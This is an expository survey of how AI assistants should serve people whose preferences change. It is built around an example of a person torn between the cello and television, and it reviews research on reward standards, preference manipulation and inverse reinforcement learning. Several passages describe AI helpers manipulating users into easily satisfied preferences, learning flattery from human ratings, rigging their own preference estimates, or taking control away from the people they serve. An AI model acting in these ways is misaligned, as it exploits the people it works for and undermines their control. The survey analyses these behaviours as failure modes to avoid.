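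Parfit described two theories that conflict here. According to the present-aim theory, a person should act on their current aims and give no special weight to later ones, which favours poetry. According to the self-interest theory, a person should do what will be best for them in the long run, even against their present desires. Carroll and colleagues find it hard to turn the self-interest theory into a rule for a helper, because "best in the long run" does not specify who is judging. They also report that Parfit doubted anyone could in practice evaluate a life from outside time, because every evaluation is made at a particular time.

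Derek at least knows how things would turn out. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers choices where people can't know this, such as whether to have a child. Someone who has never been a parent can't fully know what it will be like for them, and becoming one may change what they care about. Carroll and colleagues read Paul as arguing that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self in this way. Taking up the cello is a milder case, because Ana can give it up.

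Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) offers a way to decide despite such changes. As Carroll and colleagues describe it, a person should take a weighted average of how much their different selves value each option. Here are some invented scores out of ten for Ana:

| Option | Value to Ana now | Value to the Ana it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| A year of lessons | 2 | 9 |
| A year of television | 5 | 8 |

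With equal weights, lessons score 5.5 and television 6.5. Lessons win only if present Ana gets less than a quarter of the weight. The assistant can also give weight to past selves. If Ana at eight longed to play (10) and cared nothing for television (0), the assistant might give her a tenth of the weight and split the rest equally. Lessons would then win by 5.95 to 5.85.

The weights decide the outcome, and Carroll and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to choose them. They add that a person who reconsidered the weights at every decision could make inconsistent plans, such as starting lessons one month and dropping them the next. The scores may also count some things twice. For example, present Ana might rate lessons 2 rather than lower because she already cares a little about the person she could become.

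Tan and colleagues worry instead that dividing a person into stages ignores the practical unity that makes them one person. Ana has to practise in November to play well in June, and she does so as part of a single project, not as a bargain with a stranger. This doesn't refute Pettigrew, but it suggests that a helper should give some weight to projects that connect the stages, as well as to what each stage enjoys.

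Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives a reason to distrust some later selves. People can adapt their preferences to what they can get without meaning to, as the fox in the fable decides that the grapes it can't reach are sour. If Ana moved to a flat with thin walls and could no longer play in the evenings, she might gradually stop wanting to. A helper that looked only at how content she was afterwards would see nothing wrong.

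Tan and colleagues extend the concern to preferences that adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. Helpers can also create the poor options themselves. If an assistant never leaves time for practice, its owner may eventually stop missing practice. An easy check in Ana's case is to make the option available again, say by finding her a practice room, and see whether her interest returns. If she has been away from the cello for years, it may not return, but that wouldn't show that losing interest was good for her.

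### A model in which the helper changes the person

Carroll and colleagues built a formal model to make these choices explicit. An ordinary model of sequential decisions has states of the world, actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and one reward function that scores each step. Their model adds the person's preference state, θ, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates things. Each action can change both the world and θ. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same step can score well under one θ and badly under another.

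The definition of θ is deliberately broad and includes beliefs and moods as well as tastes. Ana therefore has a different θ when she is tired than when she is rested, although few people would say that her tastes change every evening. Carroll and colleagues leave open which of these differences should count as real change. They doubt that anyone could cleanly separate preferences from everything else that affects what people say they want.

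A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy (a rule for what the helper does in each circumstance) is best according to every preference state the person could reach. In the main example, a recommender system can either show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist in the next round, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state.

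Natural Bob scores each round with conspiracy content at −100 and each round without it at 10. Conspiracy-theorist Bob scores a round with it at 100 and a round without it at −100. Each applies the same scores to rounds in which he would be in the other state, so natural Bob doesn't want the content even if he became a believer. The totals over ten rounds are as follows.

| Policy | Natural Bob judges every round | Conspiracy-theorist Bob judges every round | Bob judges each round as he feels at the time |
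|---|---|---|---|
| Never show the content | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show it | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

The two Bobs disagree about which policy is best, so the situation is normatively ambiguous. Adding up his satisfaction as he feels it favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist, though the method may look fair. Influencing him loses the system 100 on the first round and gains it 100 on every round after that. The total over *H* rounds is 100*H* − 200, against 10*H* for doing nothing. Doing nothing scores higher over two rounds, by 20 to 0, but influence scores higher over three, by 100 to 30, and its lead keeps growing.

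This result does not depend on the particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove a version of it for cases with two preference states, predictable transitions and no way back once the person has changed. If the helper can get a higher long-run average score from the changed person than from the original, then summing satisfaction as it is felt will favour the change over a long enough period. The loss from changing someone is fixed, so even a small gain per evening eventually adds up to more. An assistant that followed this rule with Ana would have a reason to change her preferences to the ones that are easiest to satisfy.

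A defender of the rule could reply that the example has the wrong numbers. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for Bob, natural Bob should score it at −10,000. But the conspiracy theorist could raise his score too, and neither would have any reason to stop. The rule also assumes that 100 points to one Bob are worth the same as 100 points to the other, and that the value of a period is the sum of the values of its moments. Economists and philosophers dispute both assumptions.

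The obvious alternative is to score everything by the person's initial preferences, on the theory that a helper gains nothing by changing someone if the changed person's opinion doesn't count. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, the best policy under this rule is to show him conspiracy theories forever. If he returned to his natural state by chance, the system would turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, against his wishes at the time.

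Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences at the outset, when he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and keeps encouraging those patterns when he might otherwise have begun to question them. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because a client whom the chatbot has kept in one state will probably ask to stay there. Ana's assistant would face the same problem if it took its instructions from her first ten evenings.

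In another of their examples, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her sofa. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she is energised she is glad of the nudges and wants them to continue, even when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike. To distinguish them, someone has to judge which changes are good for people or which influences are legitimate.

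### Eight choices of standard

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose evaluation counts, and find a problem with each.

| Rule | Whose evaluation counts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, added up | Favours making people easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging the whole period | Earlier objections count for nothing, so it favours manipulating Bob even over a single round |
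| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock people in, or push Derek into a life he will hate |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the helper | Gives up on helping people develop further than they would have alone, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the helper may not alter how their preferences develop | Rules out beneficial influence, and often leaves nothing to do |
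| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | Ignores later costs, so it can favour clickbait that destroys a reader's trust |
| Privileged reward | One preference state that someone has picked as correct | Someone has to pick it, and serving it can still change the person for the worse, as with Derek |
| ParetoUD | Every preference state the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

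Some of these rules resemble how existing systems are trained. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over a long period come close to real-time reward, because users click according to how they feel at the time. When language models are trained on human feedback, people usually compare answers after reading them, which resembles final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this may be why such models learn to flatter, since an answer that wins the reader over gets a good rating. These parallels depend on simplifying assumptions, and training on one answer at a time can equally be seen as myopic reward.

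Having the helper plan less far ahead has mixed effects. A helper that plans only one evening at a time can't carry out a month-long campaign to change Ana's tastes, and it has less to gain from trying. But it will also miss harm that takes a month to appear. For example, it might recommend a series that ends every episode on a cliffhanger because that is an excellent choice for tonight, even though it may be a poor one for the next six weeks.

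Ideal-self accounts and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition both fall under privileged reward, so the problem of choosing the idealisation returns. Derek's case raises a second problem. Even if everyone agreed that his ambition represented his true self, serving it would turn him into someone who hated the result.

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal and the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires the helper's policy to score at least as well as inaction according to every preference state the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the helper must choose one that cannot be improved for any preference state without becoming worse for another.

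The idea has a precedent in the debate about nudges. Paul and Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made them better off. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could produce the approval meant to justify it, and proposed that the person should approve both before and after. ParetoUD extends his test to long sequences of actions and to every standpoint the person might have come to hold.

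For Bob and Diana, the only policy that passes is doing nothing. Ana's assistant might be able to do a little more. If it found an hour before dinner when she could practise and still see her programme later, Ana might think that an improvement whether she ended up a contented viewer or a devoted cellist. It couldn't book a year of lessons, because an Ana who had settled into watching television would consider them a waste of money.

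Caution of this kind does not always prevent harm. In an example from the paper's appendix, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two. He always falls one unit short of his target, so an assistant can get him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He then drinks as much as he originally wanted, but he is worried, still misses his target, and rates each day at −5 instead of −1. The policy passes ParetoUD, probably because every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, and the test doesn't measure how he feels while doing so. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess, but making someone anxious in this way seems a poor way to treat them.

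ParetoUD also needs a clear definition of inaction, as do the natural shifts and constrained rules. Inaction may be easy to define for an app that Bob could delete, but Ana's assistant has the job of planning her week. If it leaves Tuesday blank, she will come home to a remote control that is nearer than the cello, and what counts as her natural development will depend heavily on the layout of her living room.

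### Endorsement, with limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD because it would often recommend inaction. Under Constructive Alignment, their own framework, the helper pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being subject to five conditions:

- The helper must not create too much conflict between a person's layers of preference, from momentary wants to lasting values.
- The person at the end of the period must broadly endorse how it went.
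- The helper may change the person's preferences only so far.
- The helper must not make factual errors worse if those errors affect what the person wants.
- The less certain the helper is about what the person wants, the more it must keep their options open.

The endorsement condition sets a limit on how dissatisfied a person would be with the course of events, compared with readily available alternatives, judging by their final preference state, θ at time *T*. The condition handles lapses well. If Ana is glad in March that the assistant put the cello by the door in October, her irritation in October needn't count against that choice.

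Used alone, the condition on dissatisfaction would have the same defect as final reward. Bob the conspiracy theorist is delighted with how he spent the year, so his dissatisfaction is zero. The limit on influence and the condition on factual errors have to protect him. The condition on factual errors protects Ana less, because she could come to love television without believing anything false, so she depends almost entirely on the limit on influence.

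That limit compares the person's expected preferences under the helper's policy with their expected preferences under a baseline policy. It sets a ceiling on the gap at any one time and a budget for the total over the whole period. For example, Ana's preference for the cello, on a scale from 0 to 1, might stay at 0.2 without the assistant, but rise with its encouragement to 0.3 in the first week, 0.4 in the second and 0.5 in the third. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6. A ceiling of 0.25 would forbid the third week's gap.

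Some details of this measure look wrong for Ana. If her preference stays at 0.5, every further week adds 0.3 to the total, so a lasting love of the cello would eventually exceed any fixed budget, whereas a month's craze might not. The measure also compares averages. If a programme of lessons had an even chance of raising her preference to 0.4 or cutting it to 0, the average would still be 0.2, and the measure would record no influence. A better measure would compare the full range of likely outcomes and distinguish changes that last because she values them from changes that last because she is stuck.

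Kanwal and Tran do not specify how large the limits should be or which baseline to use, and they present their conditions as one possible set. They suggest that the right baseline for an educational system might be what a human tutor would do. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction. These concessions are reasonable, but they mean someone still has to decide which changes are improvements before applying the formulas.

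The condition about keeping options open is probably the most useful one for Ana. For example, while the assistant is unsure what she wants, it shouldn't let her drop out of a class with a waiting list. But some options are only available to people who commit to them. If Ana keeps every evening free, she may never play well enough to find out whether she enjoys playing well.

### Standards for the role

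Tan and colleagues propose that a helper should meet the standards of its role instead of aiming to satisfy preferences. A narrow tool should meet the standards for its particular task. A general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant, which they think the people affected should work out and agree on. The helper would still need to learn what the person prefers in order to assist well.

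They sketch what the ideal might include. A good assistant does not assume it knows someone's preferences, or that what they want in one part of life carries over to another. It recognises that some options may not be comparable, and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It helps the person make an informed choice, and lets their values grow and change without manipulating or restricting them. It also respects other people, so it might refuse to help a user who wants to harm someone.

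They argue that current methods already work somewhat like this. Developers usually ask people which of a language model's answers is more helpful or truthful, and the raters apply those standards to a stranger's request. The raters' choices are evidence of what good assistance looks like, and only indirectly of what they would want for themselves.

One advantage of the proposal is that people already know a good deal about helping someone who is changing. Music teachers, for example, teach pupils who may or may not come to love their instrument. Most know not to bully a pupil into practising or hide that progress will be slow, though few have a theory of which of the pupil's possible future selves should count. Carroll and colleagues find it somewhat encouraging that people generally manage to help each other acceptably without such a theory.

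But these standards raise the hard question again. Tan and colleagues want values to change only through "normatively acceptable" kinds of exploration, reflection, choice or drift, and someone still has to judge which kinds are acceptable. Roles also differ in how much influence they allow. A cello teacher is supposed to make Ana keener on the cello, and she can discount the teacher's enthusiasm because of that. If her assistant did the same while she thought it was neutral, she would have reason to object.

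An assistant that plans Ana's evenings can't stay neutral about everything either. It can decline to say whether music is better than television, but it has to put something in Tuesday's slot. A standard for the assistant's role can at least guide how it does this. The assistant should tell Ana what it has assumed, make the plan easy to change, and ask her again after she has had a fair chance to try both. These duties apply whether she is discovering a preference or constructing one, and the assistant can carry them out before anyone has decided which version of Ana should have the final say.

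## Mathematical results: what behaviour reveals and what the helper's prior adds

Ana's assistant has seen eight evenings of television and two of the cello. To reason back from these evenings to the preferences behind them, it can use Bayes' rule, which for two rival hypotheses takes this form:

*new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under one hypothesis ÷ its probability under the other)*

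The old odds are the helper's prior. If the helper gives a probability of 0.8 to Ana preferring television and 0.2 to her wanting to play but lapsing, the odds are 4 to 1. The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which comes from the human model. To keep the sums simple, this example leaves out for now the possibility that Ana is still finding out what she wants.

Suppose the human model predicts that, under either hypothesis, Ana would watch television on any given evening with probability 0.8. Both hypotheses then give these ten evenings a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay the same no matter how many such evenings the helper observes.

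Now suppose the model predicts that Ana would watch television on only 60% of evenings if she wanted to play. Each television evening multiplies the odds that she prefers television by 0.8 ÷ 0.6, or 1.33, and each cello evening halves them. Ten evenings multiply the odds by about 2.5, and a hundred evenings with the same proportion of television to cello multiply them by about 9,400. The probability that Ana prefers television is as follows for two helpers with different priors.

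| Evidence | Helper with a prior of 0.8 | Helper with a prior of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of evenings, if both hypotheses predict television at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Ten evenings, if lapsing predicts television at 0.6 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| A hundred evenings, if lapsing predicts television at 0.6 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

The last row shows the usual reason for not worrying about priors, which is that people who start out disagreeing end up agreeing once they have enough evidence. But the agreement here depends on the figure of 0.6, which the assistant can't learn by watching Ana. It can count how often she watches television, but not how often she would watch if she wanted to play. If the true figure is 0.8, both helpers have become almost certain because of evenings that have no bearing on the question.

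### What a rational person's behaviour leaves open

Preferences are non-identifiable when different preferences predict the same behaviour, so no amount of behavioural data can tell them apart. A mild form of this problem affects even people who never make mistakes. Computer scientists study it in inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring someone's reward function from what they do, and economists study much the same problem with dynamic discrete choice models.

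An observer could suppose that Ana gets 3 points whenever the cello comes out of its case and loses 3 whenever it goes back in. With a small adjustment for how she discounts the future, these points always cancel out, so a rational Ana would act the same way with or without them. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that points of this kind are essentially all that an observer can't determine from a rational person's behaviour, as long as the observer knows how she discounts the future and what her actions lead to.

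The gap is harmless while the assistant only chooses among plans in the world it has observed. It matters more if the assistant changes that world, for example by buying a stand so the cello never goes back in its case. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model with a wrong assumption can fit behaviour perfectly and still be bad at predicting what people would do in new conditions, though it also cites work showing that some such predictions are safe.

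The observer's model may also leave something out. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a 2026 review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model omits. If Ana can't play her cello after eight because her neighbours have a baby, an assistant that doesn't know this will conclude that she likes playing less than she does.

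### Any behaviour fits any preference

The problem gets much worse when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner, which contains all the person's biases and errors, turns the reward function into the policy the person follows. They assume that the observer already knows this policy perfectly, so more data on the person's behaviour would not help.

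Their theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. Ana's evenings are therefore compatible with her wanting most of all to be on hold with the gas company, if she would watch television four evenings in five no matter what she wanted. Conversely, any planner that could have produced her behaviour does so under some reward function, so finding a preference that fits does not show that the helper had the right human model.

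Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, the reward lost by not taking the best option every time. Suppose each evening scores 1 if Ana spends it on the activity she wants and −1 if she doesn't. Over ten evenings, the worst plan scores 20 points less than the best. An assistant that plans five evenings of television and five of cello loses 10 points whichever she wants. If it plans eight of television and two of cello, it loses 4 if she wants television but 16 if she wants the cello. No plan can guarantee a loss below 10, half the maximum. The same holds for any reward function and its negative, because any change to the plan that raises the score on one lowers the score on the other by the same amount.

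The usual answer to results like this is Occam's razor, which tells the observer to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward function. Three absurd explanations of Ana turn out to be very short:

- She has no preferences, and her planner just carries out her routine.
- She gets a point for doing whatever she does in each situation, and her planner always takes the most rewarding action.
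- She loses a point for doing whatever she does, and her planner always takes the least rewarding action.

The three absurd explanations are short because each can be built from the simplest explanation of her behaviour, whatever that is. Running the simplest explanation's planner on its reward function produces her routine, so a program for the routine need be only slightly longer than that explanation. Each absurd explanation adds a few lines to that program. All three are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be, at least in a reasonable programming language (one that can express these few steps briefly).

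The theorem's most troubling consequence is that any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has an opposite that predicts the same behaviour and is hardly any longer as a program. The opposite reverses every score in the reward function and has the planner reverse them back before using them. An explanation in which Ana loves music and hates being on hold becomes one in which she hates music and loves being on hold. Occam's razor gives no way to choose between the two, and a helper that acted on the wrong one would do about as much harm as it could.

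Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, the explanation that Ana has no preferences is still among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect it would still allow mixtures of them.

They also conjecture that any sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, in which case Occam's razor would count against the sensible one. Their arguments for this are weaker. They point out that a sensible explanation would have to specify the exact strength of every bias, that judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions, and that centuries of effort have not produced a simple formula. But an explanation can be complicated and still be the shortest one available,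 because whatever produces Ana's behaviour is complicated too. Physicists could also build absurd theories by adding a few lines to the true laws of nature, and most people don't conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The reversed Ana is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is compatible with knowing what people want. People judge each other's preferences and lapses all the time and often agree, so they must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which they did not learn from observation alone. One such assumption, that people do not systematically do what they most dislike, rules out the reversed Ana. It does not distinguish the contented viewer from the player who lapses, because both are ordinary people. Telling them apart takes more specific assumptions or a different kind of evidence.

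An appendix to the paper describes what other evidence might look like. In its example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have guessed from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer could tell which if they could read the procedure in her head and knew what its parts stood for. Hesitation and confidence, which experiments on metacognition measure, may offer a very partial view of that procedure.

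### Building in false beliefs and temptation

The donut-shop model from Evans and colleagues gets further because it builds in assumptions about how people go wrong. Its agents divide the value of a reward *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures their impatience. If *k* is 1 and each step is a day, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the agent plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives.

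"Naive" agents do not foresee this reversal and walk past the donut shop expecting to resist, while "sophisticated" agents foresee it and take a longer route. The observer starts with a prior over every combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience, randomness and type of agent, and updates them together. A detour that ends at the vegetarian cafe might come from someone avoiding donuts, or from someone who was looking for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed. The observer assigns a probability to each explanation.

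When the researchers asked 71 people to explain such routes in their own words, without any information about earlier outings, people and the model agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation, with false beliefs and plain preferences ranked above temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw the three outings from which the model had inferred, with probability 0.59, a preference for the cafe, and 54% of them drew the same conclusion. The match is encouraging, but the researchers report a margin of seven points either way, so people may have been evenly split.

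Ana's assistant can learn more from a sophisticated agent than from a naive one, because a sophisticated agent takes precautions, which a count of evenings leaves out. Suppose Ana asks a neighbour to keep her remote control on weeknights. If someone who lapses has a 20% chance of doing this in a given month and a contented viewer has a 1% chance, the request multiplies the odds that Ana is lapsing by 20. The helper with a prior of 0.8 that she prefers television drops to 0.17, and the helper with a prior of 0.3 drops to 0.02. The absence of precautions is much weaker evidence that she is contented, because a naive Ana would take none even if she were lapsing.

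### When the person is still learning

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that work of this kind, including Evans and colleagues' work, assumes that the person's policy stays the same over time. The calculation with Ana's ten evenings also assumed this, since it would have given the same answer if the evenings had come in a different order.

The order of Ana's choices matters if she is learning. Suppose she is coming to enjoy the cello, and so watches television with probability 0.9 on each of the first five evenings and 0.7 on each of the last five. If both cello evenings fell in the second half, her choices favour this hypothesis over a steady probability of 0.8 by a factor of 2.7. If both fell in the first half, they favour the steady probability by a factor of about 5.5.

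Even a helper whose model of people allows for learning may be unable to tell whether Ana is learning the right lesson. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who tries several activities and learns from experience which is best, but sometimes mistakes good outcomes for bad ones or the reverse. An observer sees only the user's choices. The paper proves that if the rate of such mistakes is fixed, the user behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a slightly different world, so the observer's probability that the user is biased stays at its prior.

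For example, suppose Ana's cello evenings really go well 50% of the time and her television evenings 80%, but she notices only 60% of the good ones. She then experiences them as going well 30% and 48% of the time, and chooses as if those were the true rates. This needn't be much of a problem for the assistant, because television is still ahead and would stay ahead unless she were more likely to count a bad evening as good than to count a good one as good.

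The same reasoning applies to a distortion that affects only the cello, which is more serious. Suppose her cello evenings go well 70% of the time and her television evenings 60%, but she still hears her old teacher's verdict and discounts half of the good cello evenings. She then experiences the cello as going well 35% of the time, gradually gives it up, and looks just like someone who prefers television.

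### Does the updating rule matter more than the prior?

Stuart Armstrong later argued, in *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, that a prior over preferences has little use by itself, and that almost the whole problem is how to update it. A helper needs what he calls a bridging law, an assumption that connects behaviour to preferences. A common one in assistance games is that the human knows their own reward function and is noisily rational. Someone might refuse heroin at first but ask for more after taking it. A helper relying on this law could treat the request as proof of a preference, and its best policy might then be to supply heroin.

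It would be truer to say that people have an imperfect idea of their own reward function and are biased. But this law is too vague to use, because it doesn't specify the imperfections or the biases. Armstrong concludes that a helper needs a joint prior over people's preferences and their behaviour, and that this prior is equivalent to the normative assumptions in the theorem.

Ana's evenings only partly support his claim. The human model outweighed the prior within a hundred evenings when the two hypotheses predicted different behaviour, but the prior alone determined the result when they predicted the same behaviour. It seems that a helper can't know how much its prior matters until it has chosen a human model.

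Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that Armstrong's heroin example mixed up two designs. In one, part of the system estimates preferences by a fixed rule, and another part acts to score well on the final estimate. The acting part can then score better by pushing the estimate towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. In the other, an assistance game, a single system treats the person's reward function as a fixed but unknown fact and reasons about it consistently. It might still give someone heroin because it wrongly inferred that they would like it, but it would not do so to manipulate its own estimate.

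Suppose the assistant gives Ana an even chance of preferring television. Its human model predicts that a contented viewer watches a new series with probability 0.8 and a would-be player with probability 0.2. The assistant picks a series with such good cliffhangers that either would watch with probability 0.9. If the estimating rule ignores the cliffhangers, the estimate rises to 0.8 when she watches and falls to 0.2 when she doesn't. Its expected value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the assistant can expect to raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.74 by choosing that series. A consistent reasoner knows that Ana is equally likely to watch it whichever she prefers, so its estimate stays at 0.5.

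Charlie Steiner added that a person in an assistance game is trying to co-operate with the helper, so they can signal what they want instead of only being watched. Ana could tell the assistant not to line up another series like that one. Such signals help most if she already knows what she wants.

Shah's argument answers the worry about rigging. But he accepted in the same exchange that the designer must still give the helper a bridging law, which connects rewards to behaviour, and that his argument assumes the reward function stays fixed. Ana's preferences are changing, so she does not fit that assumption.

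### Letting the person say what counts as a bias

Part of the bridging law could come from Ana herself. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes that a helper start from revealed preferences and correct them for bias, counting something as a bias only if the person does. Asking Ana how she regards her tiredness would therefore distinguish two cases that the tally could not. If she wishes that tiredness did not decide her evenings, the assistant should discount its effect. If she thinks being tired is an excellent reason to watch television, the assistant should leave her choices as they are.

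In this simple version, higher-order preferences override lower ones, so a third-order preference can overrule a second-order one. Someone might want to stop procrastinating, but not if it would make them less imaginative. In Armstrong's other example, most people would want their choice between two pies not to depend on whether the restaurant also has a third. But a guest who politely takes the second-largest slice of cake makes a choice that does depend on the largest slice being there, and would probably want an exception for politeness. Revising a rule because of a case like this is a small example of reflective equilibrium.

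Armstrong admits that it is unclear how to weigh the different levels, and always giving priority to the higher one seems too strong if, as Frankfurt allowed, people can form second-order preferences without much thought. To prevent manipulation, he suggests inferring preferences from data that the helper can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. For Ana, much of that record predates the cello. The helper could ask what she would have endorsed, but its choice of questions might influence her answers.

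### Four ways the helper's assumptions bias its help

A helper that aims at Ana's considered preference can go wrong because of its prior over preferences, its human model, its view of what counts as good reflection, or its own actions, which determine what evidence it gets.

A prior can be accurate on average and still lead an assistant to serve some people badly. Suppose 1,000 cello owners all behave like Ana, and 800 of them prefer television. An assistant that assumes everyone shares the majority's preference will be right about those 800 and wrong about the 200 who want to play. Watching them for longer won't correct this if the two groups behave identically. Human helpers may also use their own tastes as a prior, a tendency that studies of relatives and doctors have measured.

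Errors in the human model are harder to notice, because more evidence can make the helper more confident in the wrong answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a wrong model of decisions still yields a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own, and nothing in the result would alert the helper. Good predictions don't rule out such errors either. A helper can correctly predict that a smoker will keep smoking without recognising that they wish to quit. Simulations can measure how much harm such errors do.

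Even if the helper knew everything about Ana's present preferences, its view of good reflection would still matter. Ideal conditions for reflection might give her unlimited time and a superintelligent AI adviser instructed not to promote any values. The adviser would still have to decide what to mention first, how to word it, whether to suggest an experiment or more thought, and when to tell her that she had reflected enough. An adviser that valued openness might keep raising new possibilities and leave her undecided for years. One that valued commitment might encourage her to call herself a cellist within a month and build on that. Each adviser could think the other had led Ana to reflect badly. Observing her would not settle which was right, because they agree about what she will do and disagree only about how she should reflect.

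Designers may not notice that they have made such a choice. *Reminder*, a forum post about unsolved questions in ethics, suggests that people who work on aligning AI tend to imagine helping someone like themselves, who is willing to question their values and reflect on them carefully. Ana might not be like that. If she would rather find out what she wants by playing than by examining her reasons, an assistant designed for such people would serve her badly.

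Finally, the assistant's plans determine which situations it observes. Suppose the two Anas behave alike when they are tired, but on a rested evening a would-be player practises with probability 0.7 and a contented viewer with probability 0.2. An assistant that schedules practice only after long days at work will never learn which Ana it is helping. If it gave her five rested evenings and she practised on four of them, the odds that she wants to play would rise by a factor of about 56. The helper that started with a probability of 0.8 for television would lower it to about 0.07.

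The calculation relies on the human model's assumption that rest reveals her real preference, and the extra practice in such a trial may also change what she likes. Some trials do more harm than the uncertainty they resolve. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount results that contradict one's expectations, by making a chosen activity fail repeatedly. A biased user carries on after an unbiased one would have given up. In their simulations, it took 16 forced failures in a row to tell the two kinds of user apart reliably. A gentler version, which intervened only when users chose the activity themselves, took 27 rounds.

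For Ana, this would mean spoiling her programme for sixteen evenings to see whether she kept watching. Biechy and colleagues themselves consider that far too disruptive and say that helpers should never fabricate outcomes. The method also fails for some biases that do not depend on the user's expectations.

### Comparing priors, asking and deferring

A helper can at least check whether its plan depends on its prior. Suppose a year of lessons is worth 6 to Ana if she wants to play and −4 if she prefers television. A free hour for practice before dinner is worth 3 or −0.5 in the same two cases, and leaving her week alone is worth 0.

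| Plan | Expected value with a prior of 0.8 for television | Expected value with a prior of 0.3 for television |
|---|---|---|
| A year of lessons | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| A free hour before dinner | 0.2 | 1.95 |

The two helpers disagree about lessons, but both think the free hour is better than nothing. The assistant can offer the hour without deciding which prior is right. It should be wary of booking lessons, because that decision would depend on the prior rather than on Ana's behaviour.

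This check will not catch an error that all the versions share. After a hundred evenings, helpers with very different priors were all but certain that Ana preferred television, because they all used the same figure of 0.6. The assistant should therefore vary its human model as well, and include at least one version in which she is still learning. It would then find that its certainty disappears if lapsing predicts television with probability 0.8. Even so, it can only compare models that somebody has thought of.

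Asking Ana can provide evidence that observing her evenings can't, but the helper also needs a model of how she answers. Suppose she says she would like to play more. A would-be player might say this with probability 0.9, and a contented viewer with probability 0.4, out of politeness or because it sounds admirable. Her answer therefore multiplies the odds that she wants to play by 2.25. The two helpers' probabilities that she is a contented viewer fall from 0.8 to 0.64 and from 0.3 to 0.16, so they still disagree. Asking whether she thinks of tiredness as a reason or an obstacle would be more useful, because her answer would help correct the human model itself.

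When the versions still disagree after that, the assistant can defer to Ana. A helper that trusts a single account of her may have no reason to defer. Armstrong and Mindermann note that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person, and an assistant convinced that Ana lapses could use the same reasoning to hide her remote control. Disagreement among several plausible accounts gives the assistant a reason to defer that does not depend on any one of them being right.

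An assistant that defers to Ana must still choose when to listen to her. On Sunday afternoon, she may ask for an hour's practice on Tuesday, and at ten on Tuesday night she may ask for television. If the assistant always follows her latest instruction, it treats her as a contented viewer, and if it always holds her to the earlier one, it treats her as someone who lapses. It could ask her on Sunday which instruction should take priority, do as she says for a month, and then ask again.

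## Simulations of helping a person who is still learning

In a simulation, the programmer decides what the person will enjoy, and so can measure how much a helper benefits or harms them. Much of this work uses assistance games, in which a helper serves a person whose preferences it cannot see directly. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced these games in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". In their version, the simulated person knows from the start what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced that person with one who has to learn what they want by trying things.

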